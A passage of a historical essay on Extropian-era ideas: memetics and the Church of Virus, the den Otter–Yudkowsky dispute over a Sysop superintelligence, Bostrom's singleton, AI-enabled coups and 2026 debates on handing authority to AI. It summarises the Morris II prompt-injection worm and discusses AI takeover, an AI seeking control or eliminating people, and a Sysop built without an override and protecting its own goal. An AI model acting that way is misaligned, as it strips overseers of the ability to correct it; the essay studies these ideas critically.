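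The archaeologist Ben Cullen thought Dawkins had overlooked a point from his own field, biology. Cullen (1999), in *Parasite Ecology and the Evolution of Religion*, pointed out that the way a parasite spreads affects how harmful it becomes. A parasite that passes from parent to child needs its host to have children, so natural selection tends to make it harmless or even useful. Some wood-boring beetles, for example, can't produce males without the bacteria they inherit from their mothers. A parasite that spreads between unrelated hosts doesn't depend on their having children, so it can seriously harm them and still spread.

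Most believers get their religion from their parents, as Dawkins had stressed. By Cullen's argument, old religions should therefore be fairly benign, and the dangerous ones should be new cults that recruit strangers. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, which gained some 30,000 members in Russia within about a decade and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Cullen died that December, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen prepared the paper for publication.

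Cullen's argument is a good reply to the claim that all religion is a disease, but "benign" here means only that a religion doesn't stop its followers from raising children who keep the faith. Such a religion could still make people miserable or teach false doctrines.

### A religion designed on purpose

The Church of Virus was based on the idea that if religions succeed because they contain effective memes, someone who understands memes should be able to build a better religion. The church existed by August 1996, although some later accounts date it to the early 2000s. That month, when an Extropian was compiling a transhumanist reading list, McFadzean recommended the church's list and signed himself "Memetic Engineer". In Grant's lexicon, a memetic engineer is someone who consciously devises memes to change other people's behaviour, such as a writer of manifestos or commercials.

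The best surviving summary of the church's creed comes from an argument about email formatting. In 2002 a newcomer named Ashton mocked the unusual notation some members used for quoting one another, and said it kept "the cult factor high". Hermit (2002) answered him at length in *Re:client-side empty eyesockets the wave of the future?*, posted on the Extropy Institute's message board, and quoted the church's statements about itself.

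According to these statements, Virus was "a memetically engineered atheistic religion". It would compete with traditional religions by spreading memes that helped humanity to survive and evolve, and it offered its followers a meaningful life and a route to immortality "without resorting to mystical delusions". Its three virtues were reason, empathy and vision, and its three "senseless sins" were dogmatism, apathy and hypocrisy. Anyone who worked towards its goals, avoided the sins and aspired to the virtues could be a member, or "Virian". Most of the church's activity took place on a mailing list and a web forum.

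Hermit then compared the church with a nine-point description of a cult from *Skeptic* magazine and decided that it met none of the points. He was probably right about most of them, since members did not have to treat any leader as infallible, and the church was open about what it was doing. But one point was the use of persuasive techniques to recruit followers and reinforce their beliefs, and it is hard to see how a church founded by a memetic engineer to propagate memes could avoid that. The church also described itself as the best possible framework for living and thinking, which seems inconsistent with its belief that dogmatism is a sin.

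The church's attitude to belief was odder still, since Hermit said it rejected belief altogether. He defined a belief as something a person accepts provisionally when the evidence is insufficient or contradicts it. Rejecting belief in this sense rules out most forecasts as well as faith. Anyone deciding in 2002 whether to prepare for superintelligence had to act on insufficient evidence, and would still have had to decide even if they refused to hold provisional opinions.

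The church had little to say about AI. The purpose, virtues and sins that Hermit quoted don't mention it, and the reading list included it alongside evolution, philosophy, complexity and space. Other online religions were more interested in it. OldaVista, a directory of old web pages, lists the Church of Virus near the First Church of Wintermute, whose members drew on William Gibson's novels and expected the internet to become sentient.

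The church matters to this history mainly because its pages shared an internet domain, named "lucifer", with the archive where More sent people looking for old Extropian posts. McFadzean evidently ran the whole site. Someone who came to read about uploading could therefore easily find a page about memes, and at least one reader who later became important to AI safety visited the church's pages.

### Engineering the Singularity meme

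In December 1996, during the quarrel over "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky was also discussing how to publicise the Singularity. Another member told him that memetic engineering was just sales. Yudkowsky replied that a meme was "a self-advertising product", meaning that the designer can change the idea itself as well as the way people present it. When the other member asked for a reference work, he linked to a lexicon, almost certainly Grant's, on the Church of Virus site.

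They had also discussed why Nazism spread so well, and Yudkowsky thought self-righteousness was part of the answer. He did not intend to put any into the Singularity meme, even if the meme failed without it. But if he decided the meme would become self-righteous anyway, he might add a small amount himself, in a form that would keep out worse kinds. Dawkins had tried something similar with a virus on his own hard disk. He disabled its instructions but left its identifying signature, hoping later copies would treat the disk as already infected. He never found out whether this worked.

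In January 1997 Yudkowsky warned the list that if pure Extropianism was unpopular, it would mutate into something popular. Tom Morrow, co-founder of *Extropy*, extended this warning in *Hextropianism* (1997). He wrote that ordinary Extropianism suited people because it satisfied desires they already had, such as the will to survive, but that a mutant version might spread to new followers before draining its current ones, as Ebola does. He offered humour as an inoculation and directed readers to some silly material on his own website.

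Ebola is a poor example of what he feared, because it makes people so ill that outbreaks usually end. Dawkins had noted that a computer virus will not spread far if it destroys every machine immediately. A movement is a more lasting danger if it leaves its members healthy enough to recruit others and takes only part of their money or judgement. Humour is probably some protection, since it is hard to revere a leader while making fun of him, but many odd movements have had a sense of humour.

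Yudkowsky kept the concern after he stopped talking much about memes. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007), he argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members constantly work against it, just as a house stays cooler than the outdoors only while the air conditioner is running. He drew the comparison from physics rather than disease, but he had been making much the same point about the Extropians ten years earlier, so in this case the idea plainly passed from the list to the rationalist movement that grew up around his writing.

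### The global brain

The Principia Cybernetica project, which Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn started around 1990, also applied evolutionary thinking to whole societies. It tried to build a philosophy out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) predicted that people would join their nervous systems directly and become "super-beings", as single cells had once joined to form animals. They expected this to bring a kind of immortality. Not everyone would take part, but those who did would be the ones to explore space.

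*The Cybernetic Manifesto*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, defines knowledge as a model that a system can use to make predictions and decisions. This definition doesn't require the system to be one person. A network of people and computers might know things that none of its members know, just as a large company can build an airliner although no employee could design all of it.

Heylighen, who joined the project early, thought the World Wide Web could become the nervous system of such a network. He and Johan Bollen tested a small version in the mid-1990s. They put 150 common English nouns on separate web pages and asked visitors to click on whichever linked word seemed most closely related to the word on the page. The software strengthened links that people used, and if many people went from A to B and then to C, it also strengthened a direct link from A to C. Related words gradually became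 linked without anyone planning the arrangement.

This was a sensible way to organise a website, and it resembles how connections between neurons strengthen with use. It doesn't show that a larger network would have goals or look after its members. The comparison with cells is weakest here, because nearly all the cells in an animal carry the same genes. A liver cell that works for the body and dies still helps copies of its genes get passed on. People in a network don't have that common interest. Even in animals, cells sometimes multiply in ways that harm the body, which is how cancer begins.

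The global brain overlaps with one of Vinge's four routes to superintelligence, in which a computer network and its users together become superintelligent. Ben Goertzel took part in the global-brain discussions and wrote a book on intelligence emerging from the internet. AI safety took little from the idea because most of its founders expected a single program to become superintelligent and wanted to know what that program would do.

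### Why academic memetics faded

For a few years memetics looked as if it might become a science. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave memes a large part in his theory of consciousness, and in 1999 the psychologist Susan Blackmore published *The Meme Machine*, which argued that human brains had grown large because they were good at copying memes. The online *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005. In its last issue, the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds wrote that memetics had failed because comparing memes with genes had not helped anyone explain or predict more than they already could.

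Memeticists could not agree on what counted as one meme. Geneticists can find a stretch of DNA and compare it between two animals, but Christianity might be one meme or ten thousand. Each person's neurons also store an idea differently, so there is nothing physical to compare.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a deeper objection in 2000. Suppose you briefly show someone a meaningless scribble and ask them to redraw it, then show their drawing to a second person, and so on. By the tenth drawing, the scribble will look quite different. If you start with a five-pointed star instead, the tenth drawing will still be a star, because each person recognises the shape and draws their own star rather than copying the exact lines. Sperber argued that most culture is like the star. Ideas stay stable because human minds tend to rebuild them in the same way, so natural selection among accurate copies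 explains less than memeticists thought.

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied in 2002 that culture can evolve even when individuals copy badly. If people learn from several others and tend to follow the majority, their separate mistakes partly cancel out, and a tradition can remain stable across the group. This argument supported cultural evolution but not memetics, because their models didn't need memes. Researchers in cultural evolution had been building such mathematical models since the 1970s, and they took over most of the questions that memeticists had asked.

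The idea of a mind virus survived outside universities, mostly as an insult. In *A search for meming*, Smith cites Elon Musk's complaints about both a "woke" and an "extinctionist" mind virus. Smith mainly objects to the idea because adults rarely change their beliefs quickly. He draws on the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, who describes beliefs as models the brain uses to predict what will happen. A new model takes time to build and has to fit the models a person already has.

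Smith is right that the metaphor makes people sound more passive than they are. But he limits his argument to adults, while Dawkins was mainly worried about children, and an idea that takes hold slowly can still be an infection. Smith's better point is that advertisers would pay enormous sums for a reliable way to make ideas spread, and after decades of trying they still don't have one.

### Selection without human minds

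Some people who study extreme risks still use the word "meme". *Memetic Mythology for the End Times*, a booklet on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), applies "memeplex", another word for a meme-complex, to religions, governments and currencies. It is more favorable to them than Dawkins was and credits the most successful ones with usually helping people survive. By then "meme" was common everywhere, so its use at Cambridge isn't evidence of Extropian influence.

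The term "information hazard" has a closer personal link, since Nick Bostrom, a former member of the list, defined it in 2011 as a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Memeticists had mostly worried about false ideas that spread too easily, whereas an information hazard can be a dull technical fact that hardly anyone repeats. Both worries apply to cases like Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI. Some readers thought that just knowing about the thought experiment was dangerous. Bostrom could have reached his definition from the long debate about nuclear secrets, without memetics.

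Other writers have applied natural selection to AI systems. In 2004 Bostrom warned that competition among future minds might favour those that gave up play, and perhaps consciousness, to work more efficiently. Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to the systems AI companies build in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on those that did well, and the most widely used have the most successors. Hendrycks expected this to favour systems that gain influence and are hard to replace, whether or not anyone wants those traits.

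One objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people do the selecting, as dog breeders did when they bred wolves over many generations into animals that are mostly fond of humans. Hendrycks answers that companies under competitive pressure can't choose freely, because a firm that rejects a profitable but worrying system may lose to one that accepts it. How much this matters depends on the number of competitors and on whether buyers can recognise the worrying trait. If a system only appears obedient, its users will select for the appearance. Developers also change their models deliberately between generations, which breeders could not do, so selection is only one of the forces shaping the models. Hendrycks's argument owes more to evolutionary biology than to the mailing lists, although Moravec had told a similar story about abandoned robots.

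*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to culture. Until recently every idea needed human minds to carry it, so a culture that destroyed its people usually disappeared with them. If AIs write, read and pass on much of the world's culture, harmful ideas could lose this check. Similarly, the bacteria in Cullen's beetles are harmless because they can reach the next generation only through the beetle, and they might not stay harmless if they had another route. Kulveit and colleagues seem to have reached this argument through modern research on cultural evolution rather than through Cullen or the Church of Virus.

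The chatbot personas that Adele Lopez described in September 2025 look like the best example yet of memes in the old sense. Some users posted prompts that readers could paste into a new conversation to call up a similar persona, and those readers might then post prompts of their own. This process involves copying, variation and a reason for some versions to spread further than others. The personas also pass between strangers, which by Cullen's rule should make them more harmful than ideas that people inherit.

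But Sperber's star example raises the same problem here. If a chatbot tends to produce mystical talk about spirals in any long, flattering conversation, two users may meet similar characters although neither copied anything from the other. To test for copying, someone could start many conversations with the same model, give the prompt in only half of them, and count how often the character appears in each half. A large difference would be evidence of copying, while a small one would suggest that the model produces the character independently each time.

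Dawkins's two conditions fit language models better than they fit people. A model can copy a long text without a mistake, and developers train it to follow written instructions. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed how an attacker could exploit both abilities. They wrote an email containing a prompt that made an AI email assistant leak private data and copy the prompt into its replies, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. They tested this worm in a laboratory and named it Morris II, after Robert Morris, the student who wrote the Internet Worm that Dawkins had used as an example.

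## The threat view: a Power that is not you

D. den Otter expected a superintelligence to kill him, so he did not want one as an heir or a god. He posted often to the Extropians list, and by March 1999, sixteen months before the Singularity Institute existed, he was arguing that people should fear every superintelligence except one they became themselves. He argued entirely from self-interest. Yudkowsky also appealed to self-interest in his replies, and eventually proposed a single machine that would keep the peace throughout the Solar System.

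### Den Otter's case

Many people on the list expected technology to produce Powers eventually, and thought a person might become one by uploading and then improving the uploaded mind. Den Otter argued that anyone living alongside a Power would be completely at its mercy, however kindly it behaved at first, because humans can't predict what a Power will do and could resist it no better than "monkeys with fancy toys" could resist God. He thought this was true whether the Power started as a program or as somebody's brain. He concluded that the only safe Power is yourself, so a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could upload.

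Den Otter thought every libertarian would have to agree with his argument, which does extend the Extropians' dislike of being ruled to include rule by machines. When Yudkowsky asked whether he was certain enough of his own morality to turn down an AI that might know better, den Otter replied that if "objective morality" told him to die, it could "go and kiss my ass".

Michael Lorrey, another member, pointed out that if everyone followed this rule, nobody would ever upload, because somebody has to go first and everyone else would have a reason to stop them. He suggested screening the first candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter answered that the screening would catch only bad liars, and that even a kind person might become a genocidal Power. He wanted a small group to get as rich as possible, pay for the technology and upload at the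 same moment, so that each had an equal chance. He admitted that he did not know what would happen after that.

If uploading can turn a kind person into a murderer, it could change den Otter just as much. Yudkowsky told him in January 2000 that a change drastic enough to erase his concern for others might also erase his concern for himself. Den Otter thought self-concern would last longer, because a mind has to survive to achieve almost any goal, while altruism is useful only among equals. That is a reason to expect the new Power to preserve itself, but not necessarily den Otter's memories or anything he cared about.

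### One chance in six billion

Yudkowsky thought it was dangerous to wait. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought 2040 was a realistic date for the first human to become a Power. He thought 2020 was realistic for an AI, but hoped that a project starting soon could succeed by 2006.

In his reply to den Otter, Yudkowsky argued that if Powers that began as AIs were hostile, Powers that began as humans almost certainly would be too. In that case only the first person to upload would benefit. An average person's chance of being first was one in six billion, and everybody who reasoned like den Otter would try to sabotage everybody else. Yudkowsky called this "a snake-pit" and gave den Otter at most a one in a hundred chance of being first. He concluded that den Otter should want an AI Power as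 fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

This conclusion depends heavily on the war Yudkowsky expected, which has not happened. Suppose civilisation has an even chance of lasting until people can upload. Waiting then gives den Otter a 50 percent chance of a good outcome if Powers are friendly and a 0.5 percent chance (½ × 1/100) if they are hostile. Building an AI now guarantees him a good outcome if Powers are friendly and gives him no chance if they are hostile. Building is therefore better if the chance that Powers are friendly is above about 1 percent. But if civilisation is sure to last, waiting is always better, because he still gets the good outcome if Powers are friendly and has a 1 percent chance of it if they are hostile.

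Yudkowsky preferred an AI to a human as the first Power because, he said, he would trust no human, including himself, as much as a mind whose source code he could read. This reason is much weaker now, because reading the code of a modern neural network reveals very little about what the network will try to do.

### What the Sysop would control

Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument on 12 March 2000 in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. He now proposed that people stop competing to become the only Power and instead build a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would let den Otter upload and improve himself but would not let him harm anyone. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his book-length plan for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky defined the Sysop as a superintelligent AI that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System.

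On an ordinary computer, a program saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which writes the file to the disk if the program has permission. The Sysop would control access to the physical world in much the same way. You could ask it for a new body, a house on Mars or an upgrade to superintelligence, and it would provide them. It would refuse if you asked it to kill someone, to give you more than your share of the Solar System's resources, or to upload someone against their will. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

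Everyone could keep growing, but the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than any of the people it protected. Otherwise an upgraded den Otter might think of a harmful request that looked harmless. The Sysop would also need either much stronger physical defences than his or a rule that he could affect the outside world only through the API. Yudkowsky expected it to use the API.

Six days later, Yudkowsky suggested that even a small Power could design software that a larger one could not escape. He compared it to Java, a programming language whose web programs ran inside a restricted environment. If he was right, the Sysop wouldn't need to stay ahead of everyone, but he did not explain how this fitted with the earlier claim that it did.

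Yudkowsky thought den Otter's group would end up building a Sysop anyway. If a thousand people uploaded together and attacking was easier than defending, he argued, they would fight until one of them owned everything. Each of them would be better off with a treaty, but they couldn't trust one another to enforce it, so they would have to create a mind that wasn't any of them. Den Otter suggested that the threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace instead, as it had between nuclear powers. Yudkowsky replied that this would fail between Powers, partly because whoever struck first could win outright.

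### How free would people be?

Yudkowsky claimed that life under a Sysop would feel as free as being the only Power, unless you most wanted to violate other people's rights. Den Otter said that Yudkowsky was confusing being able to go anywhere with being your own master. Under the Sysop, den Otter would carry a partial prison in his head, like the young criminal in *A Clockwork Orange* whom the state conditions against violence. He would rather have a smaller territory of his own, as far as possible from any potential enemy.

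The philosopher Philip Pettit had drawn a similar distinction in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with an easygoing master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere at any moment. By this standard, nobody under a Sysop is free, no matter how many of their wishes it grants.

Yudkowsky told den Otter that keeping control had become a "Ruling Argument" for him, one that overrode any calculation, when it was only a means of surviving and enjoying life. The criticism is fair if den Otter wanted control only to stay safe. If he also wanted it for its own sake, no estimate of his chances of survival could prove him wrong.

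### Thirty percent against a tenth of one percent

On 14 March Yudkowsky tried to get all the leading Extropians to agree on the Sysop. He estimated a probability of "at least 30%" that it would work, and "no more than 0.1%" that any one person would succeed by uploading without a Sysop, even with the technology available. He told the list to imagine two boxes with those chances of survival and to ignore everything else, because 0.3 is more than 0.001.

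A few hours later, a member called sayke put uploading at about 70 percent and the Sysop at no more than 0.1 percent. He said he had made his numbers up, and asked where Yudkowsky had got his. Den Otter asked the same question the next day. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30 percent "out of thin air". He based his own 0.1 percent on symmetry: if a thousand people want to be the only Power and none has an advantage, each has one chance in a thousand.

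He then defended giving the Sysop a 10 to 70 percent chance of success. He thought nobody could justify a higher figure, partly because astronomers see no sign of superintelligences elsewhere. He also thought nobody knew enough to be more than 90 percent sure of failure. But people can be very sure that a complicated plan will fail without knowing which part will go wrong. If the Sysop needs five independent things to go right and each has an even chance, its chance of success is about 3 percent.

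Den Otter eventually accepted the range as "reasonable enough", though somewhat optimistic. He added that if those were his odds of surviving an operation, he would want his cryonics organisation standing by.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance that uploading would succeed matters less than the size of the prize. Within a year he had used one in six billion, one in a hundred and one in a thousand, but even one in a hundred is only a tenth of his lowest estimate for the Sysop. He estimated that each person would get 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with under a Sysop, while a sole Power would get 10⁵⁶, a billion times as many. At his estimate of a one-in-a-billion chance, uploading gives an average of 10⁴⁷ particles, compared with 7 × 10⁴⁶ for the Sysop at his highest estimate of its chances. On these figures, uploading would have been the better choice for den Otter if he had simply wanted as much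 matter as possible.

The case for the Sysop therefore depends on the claim that a thousand times as much matter doesn't make life a thousand times as much fun. Yudkowsky had made this claim several days earlier, and it is very plausible for a human being. When he asked den Otter to choose between a guaranteed one six-billionth of the Solar System and one chance in six billion of getting it all, den Otter took the guaranteed share. But den Otter thought the example was unrealistic, since his real rivals were a small technological elite and most people would "never know what hit them".

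The two boxes also leave out several possibilities:

- A Sysop that lets people survive might not give them good lives. In January den Otter had complained that a Power could keep people alive and still torture them or leave them in "some backwater simulation".
- There may be no single winner. Hanson (1994), in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, an article for *Extropy*, described a society with huge numbers of uploads who copy themselves and compete for work. Wages fall, but total wealth rises. It isn't an attractive future for everyone, but an upload's chance of surviving in it could be much better than one in a thousand.
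- Builders could spend longer on the Sysop. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry partly because 150,000 people die every day, which comes to about 550 million in ten years. With six billion people at stake, a ten-year delay would save lives on balance if it raised the Sysop's chance of working by more than about nine percentage points and no war came first.

The choice between the boxes is much simpler for people who care about others. A 30 percent chance of saving six billion people saves 1.8 billion on average, while a fight to be the only Power saves one person. Yudkowsky's argument should therefore appeal far more to altruists than to den Otter.

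### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

Den Otter asked the list to imagine a government proposing to put a chip in everyone's head to monitor their behaviour and stop them from harming one another. Most Extropians would be furious, and he asked why the same arrangement became acceptable when whoever ran it was more intelligent. He would support a Sysop only temporarily and in desperate circumstances, such as when self-copying nanomachines were eating the planet and nothing else could stop them.

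Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would be intolerable if humans ran it. He explained that humans evolved to abuse power because their ancestors gained from doing so, whereas an AI has no such ancestors and is no more likely to become corrupt than a robot is to lust after women. He had considered an override that would let the programmers stop the Sysop, but decided that the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one, so the programmers would have to get the Sysop right the first time.

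This is an explanation of why people seize power, but rulers also do terrible harm by mistake, and subjects can't correct the mistakes of a ruler they can't remove. Removing the override made the Sysop's builders almost entirely dependent on their own competence. The comparison with a robot is also less convincing now that developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about how people sought and gained power.

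Den Otter had a better argument than the one about corruption. He said that any mind with goals must survive to achieve them, that survival requires control over its surroundings, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control. So a machine might eliminate people even if it had no evolved desire to dominate them. Yudkowsky replied that destroying people would make no sense for a Sysop whose goal was to protect them, but conceded that it might for a machine whose goal was to manufacture shoes. Three years later Bostrom made a similar point about a superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips, and the example became one of the best known in AI safety.

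By this stage they disagreed mainly about whether the Sysop would keep its original goal. Den Otter thought a small fault might make it abandon the goal, and that such a mind could do thousands of years of thinking in even a few hours. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving mind to find and repair its own faults. But a mind can repair only the faults it recognises. If its goal is wrong, it may regard the goal as correct and protect it.

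Other people also raised the charge of tyranny. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who remembers hearing Yudkowsky present the idea to five people at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001, sums up the audience's complaint as "benevolent dictator is still dictator". The post was written more than twenty years after the talk, so the wording may not be exact. In September 2000 Eugen Leitl, who favoured banning this kind of research, told Yudkowsky he was "getting sick" of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be. On SL4 in December 2001, one member called the Sysop a noble goal but doubted that anyone could define the "most perfect universe" in a way everybody would accept. People can easily agree on a rule against murder, but a Sysop would also have to decide how much of the Solar System a newborn child should get, and whether a person who makes a million copies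 of himself gets a million shares.

### One mind or several?

Den Otter proposed guarding against a bad Sysop by building three to ten of them and acting only on majority votes, as the Space Shuttle's computers did. Yudkowsky scornfully asked what a designer could do with a group of minds that he couldn't do with one, and accused den Otter of treating machines as people.

Voting helps if each Sysop is reliable. If three of them each have a 90 percent chance of working and fail independently, at least two will work about 97 percent of the time. But if each has Yudkowsky's 30 percent chance of working, at least two will work only about 22 percent of the time, which is worse than relying on one. The Sysops probably wouldn't fail independently either, because a mistake in the builders' theory would affect every copy. NASA worried about the same problem and had a different company write the software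 for the Shuttle's backup computer.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute over one mind or many in a 2008 blog debate and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could improve so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected useful discoveries to spread between projects, so that many AIs would develop together and trade with one another. So far several AI companies have stayed fairly close together, as Hanson predicted. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, because he was mainly describing what would happen once an AI could redesign itself with little human help.

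### Bostrom's singleton

Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its lasting name, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the most important features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would be singletons. Bostrom's other examples include a friendly superintelligent machine, roughly the Sysop, and an uploaded person who achieves world domination, roughly what den Otter wanted to be.

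Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve problems that competing powers can't. For example, it could stop arms races or prevent a rush to colonise space that would burn up most of the resources there. Such a machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable, while people lived lives as varied as those in a liberal democracy.

Bostrom also explained why a bad singleton would be so dangerous. When one country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these remedies works if a single ruler governs the whole civilisation, and good surveillance might keep that ruler in power for ever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

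Bostrom had certainly discussed Powers with both men. In March 2000 Yudkowsky reminded den Otter that the two of them and Bostrom had once been "tearing apart" an idea of Anders Sandberg's about how to design one. But Bostrom's essay doesn't cite the Sysop. It cites Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the possibility that one group might use a breakthrough to gain a decisive lead. The personal connection is well documented, but it doesn't show that Bostrom got the concept from the thread.

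### Who would hold the power?

The fear of somebody else's superintelligence has been part of the AI industry from early on. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, reminded Elon Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work). Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one, and Sutskever objected that the company structure Musk wanted could let Musk do the same. Their dispute closely resembles den Otter's snake-pit, although nothing suggests that any of them had read him.

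*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems do those jobs, a would-be dictator may need almost no one's consent. Even if Yudkowsky is right that an AI won't be corrupt, an obedient AI could still be very useful to a corrupt person.

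In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies quarrelled in public over how much authority people should give machines. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told The New York Times in February that people would want to let AI make "life-critical" decisions. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

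Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people in AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it. It is hard to judge how widespread the view is, because Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic and Mills's account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed sources.

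Amodei replied the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its article.

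Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" earlier that month, so he and Amodei say much the same thing about who should govern.

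On this evidence, Amodei is not proposing a Sysop, which would govern everyone and could never be voted out. But his distinction between jobs and government is harder to apply when the job is part of governing. If AI systems write a country's laws, advise its ministers and run its police, voters may still choose the government but have little influence over what it does.

Nobody could collect accident statistics for a Sysop before putting one in charge, and nobody would be able to remove it if it turned out badly. People who favour handing over more decisions often point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense to let them drive once they are safer than humans. That argument works for cars because there are millions of journeys to count, and a city can take the cars off the road if they crash too often.

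## Would a superior mind be good of its own accord?

If great intelligence made a mind good, nobody would need to ask who monitors the Sysop. Moravec expected his robots to pick up human values along with human knowledge, and the young Yudkowsky expected the Powers to work out for themselves what was right. Yudkowsky gave his reasons during the 1996 quarrel over "Singularity-worship" and later became one of the harshest critics of that reasoning.

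### The argument of December 1996

Damien Sullivan had asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, when his own meaning for a chicken's life was to feed him. On 3 December Yudkowsky replied with an argument about how minds handle goals:

1. Most goals are worth pursuing only because they serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop their nose itching. If there is already a tissue within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so a mind does better if it can check what justifies its goals.
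2. The chain of justifications soon ends. Evolution made itching unpleasant, and nothing further justifies wanting it to stop. Most human goals end in built-in ones like this, or in goals that people absorbed while growing up and have never questioned.
3. A Power would question all its goals automatically. It would then form the idea of a goal that justifies itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life. He compared it to the First Cause, which needs no earlier cause, and expected it to be just as independent of any observer.
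4. A Power that could not find the Meaning at once would adopt the interim goal of looking for it, as Yudkowsky had done himself.
5. If the Meaning, or the search for it, can override built-in goals, the Power will be ethical.

The last step is conditional, but by the end of the message Yudkowsky dropped the condition and wrote that the Powers "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

The same "if" explains why Yudkowsky distrusted Laws of Robotics, the fixed rules against harming people in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. If builders make such rules too strong to override, a Power that discovers the right thing to do may be unable to do it. Yudkowsky warned that this could backfire "in a major, major way".

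He wrote that if human lives have an objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that if they don't, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether people got "ground up for spare atoms". He believed that lives did have meaning and said this belief was not all faith, but he had not published his other reasons.

### Why would a mind want its goals justified?

The argument fails at the third step. Checking a goal is useful when the goal is supposed to serve another one. A chess program benefits from checking whether a move helps it win, but not from checking whether winning is justified, because winning serves no further goal of the program. A mind might still ask out of curiosity and correctly conclude that nothing justifies its deepest goal. That gives it a reason to change the goal only if it already wants its goals to be justified. Many people do want this, and Yudkowsky wanted it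 very much. But they got this desire from evolution and upbringing, and according to the second step, neither can justify a goal.

A mind that did want a self-justifying goal might not find one, and if it did, the goal might not favour people. Yudkowsky mentioned pleasure as a candidate and argued that, if pleasure were such a goal, everyone's pleasure would matter. But a Power that cared only about pleasure might replace people with something that felt more of it.

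By 1997 he had added an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, which he later described in the 2008 autobiographical essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. The better choice overall is therefore the one that is better if life has meaning, however unlikely that is. He thought people had failed to find the meaning of life because the problem was too hard for them, so if life had meaning, the better choice was to build something that could find it.

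Yudkowsky's mistake was to count the outcome as zero if life has no objective meaning. Most people would still prefer to stay alive in that case. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that life has an objective meaning, and that building a superintelligence gains 10 if it does but loses 100 if it doesn't, because the machine kills people who wanted to live. The average result is a loss of 45. Yudkowsky's calculation left this loss out because it assumed that people's wishes count for nothing unless something objective supports them.

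In 2008 he traced the error to how he had understood the word "should". He had thought of it as a force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do, and had assumed without noticing that being right was the same as being able to persuade every mind. But if some argument made every mind that heard it count grains of sand for ever, counting sand would still not be right.

Yudkowsky was reconstructing his old views from memory, and he asked readers not to make him reread what he had written at the time. But the 1996 message supports his account, because its remark about spare atoms relies on the same reasoning.

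### A fallback in case life is meaningless

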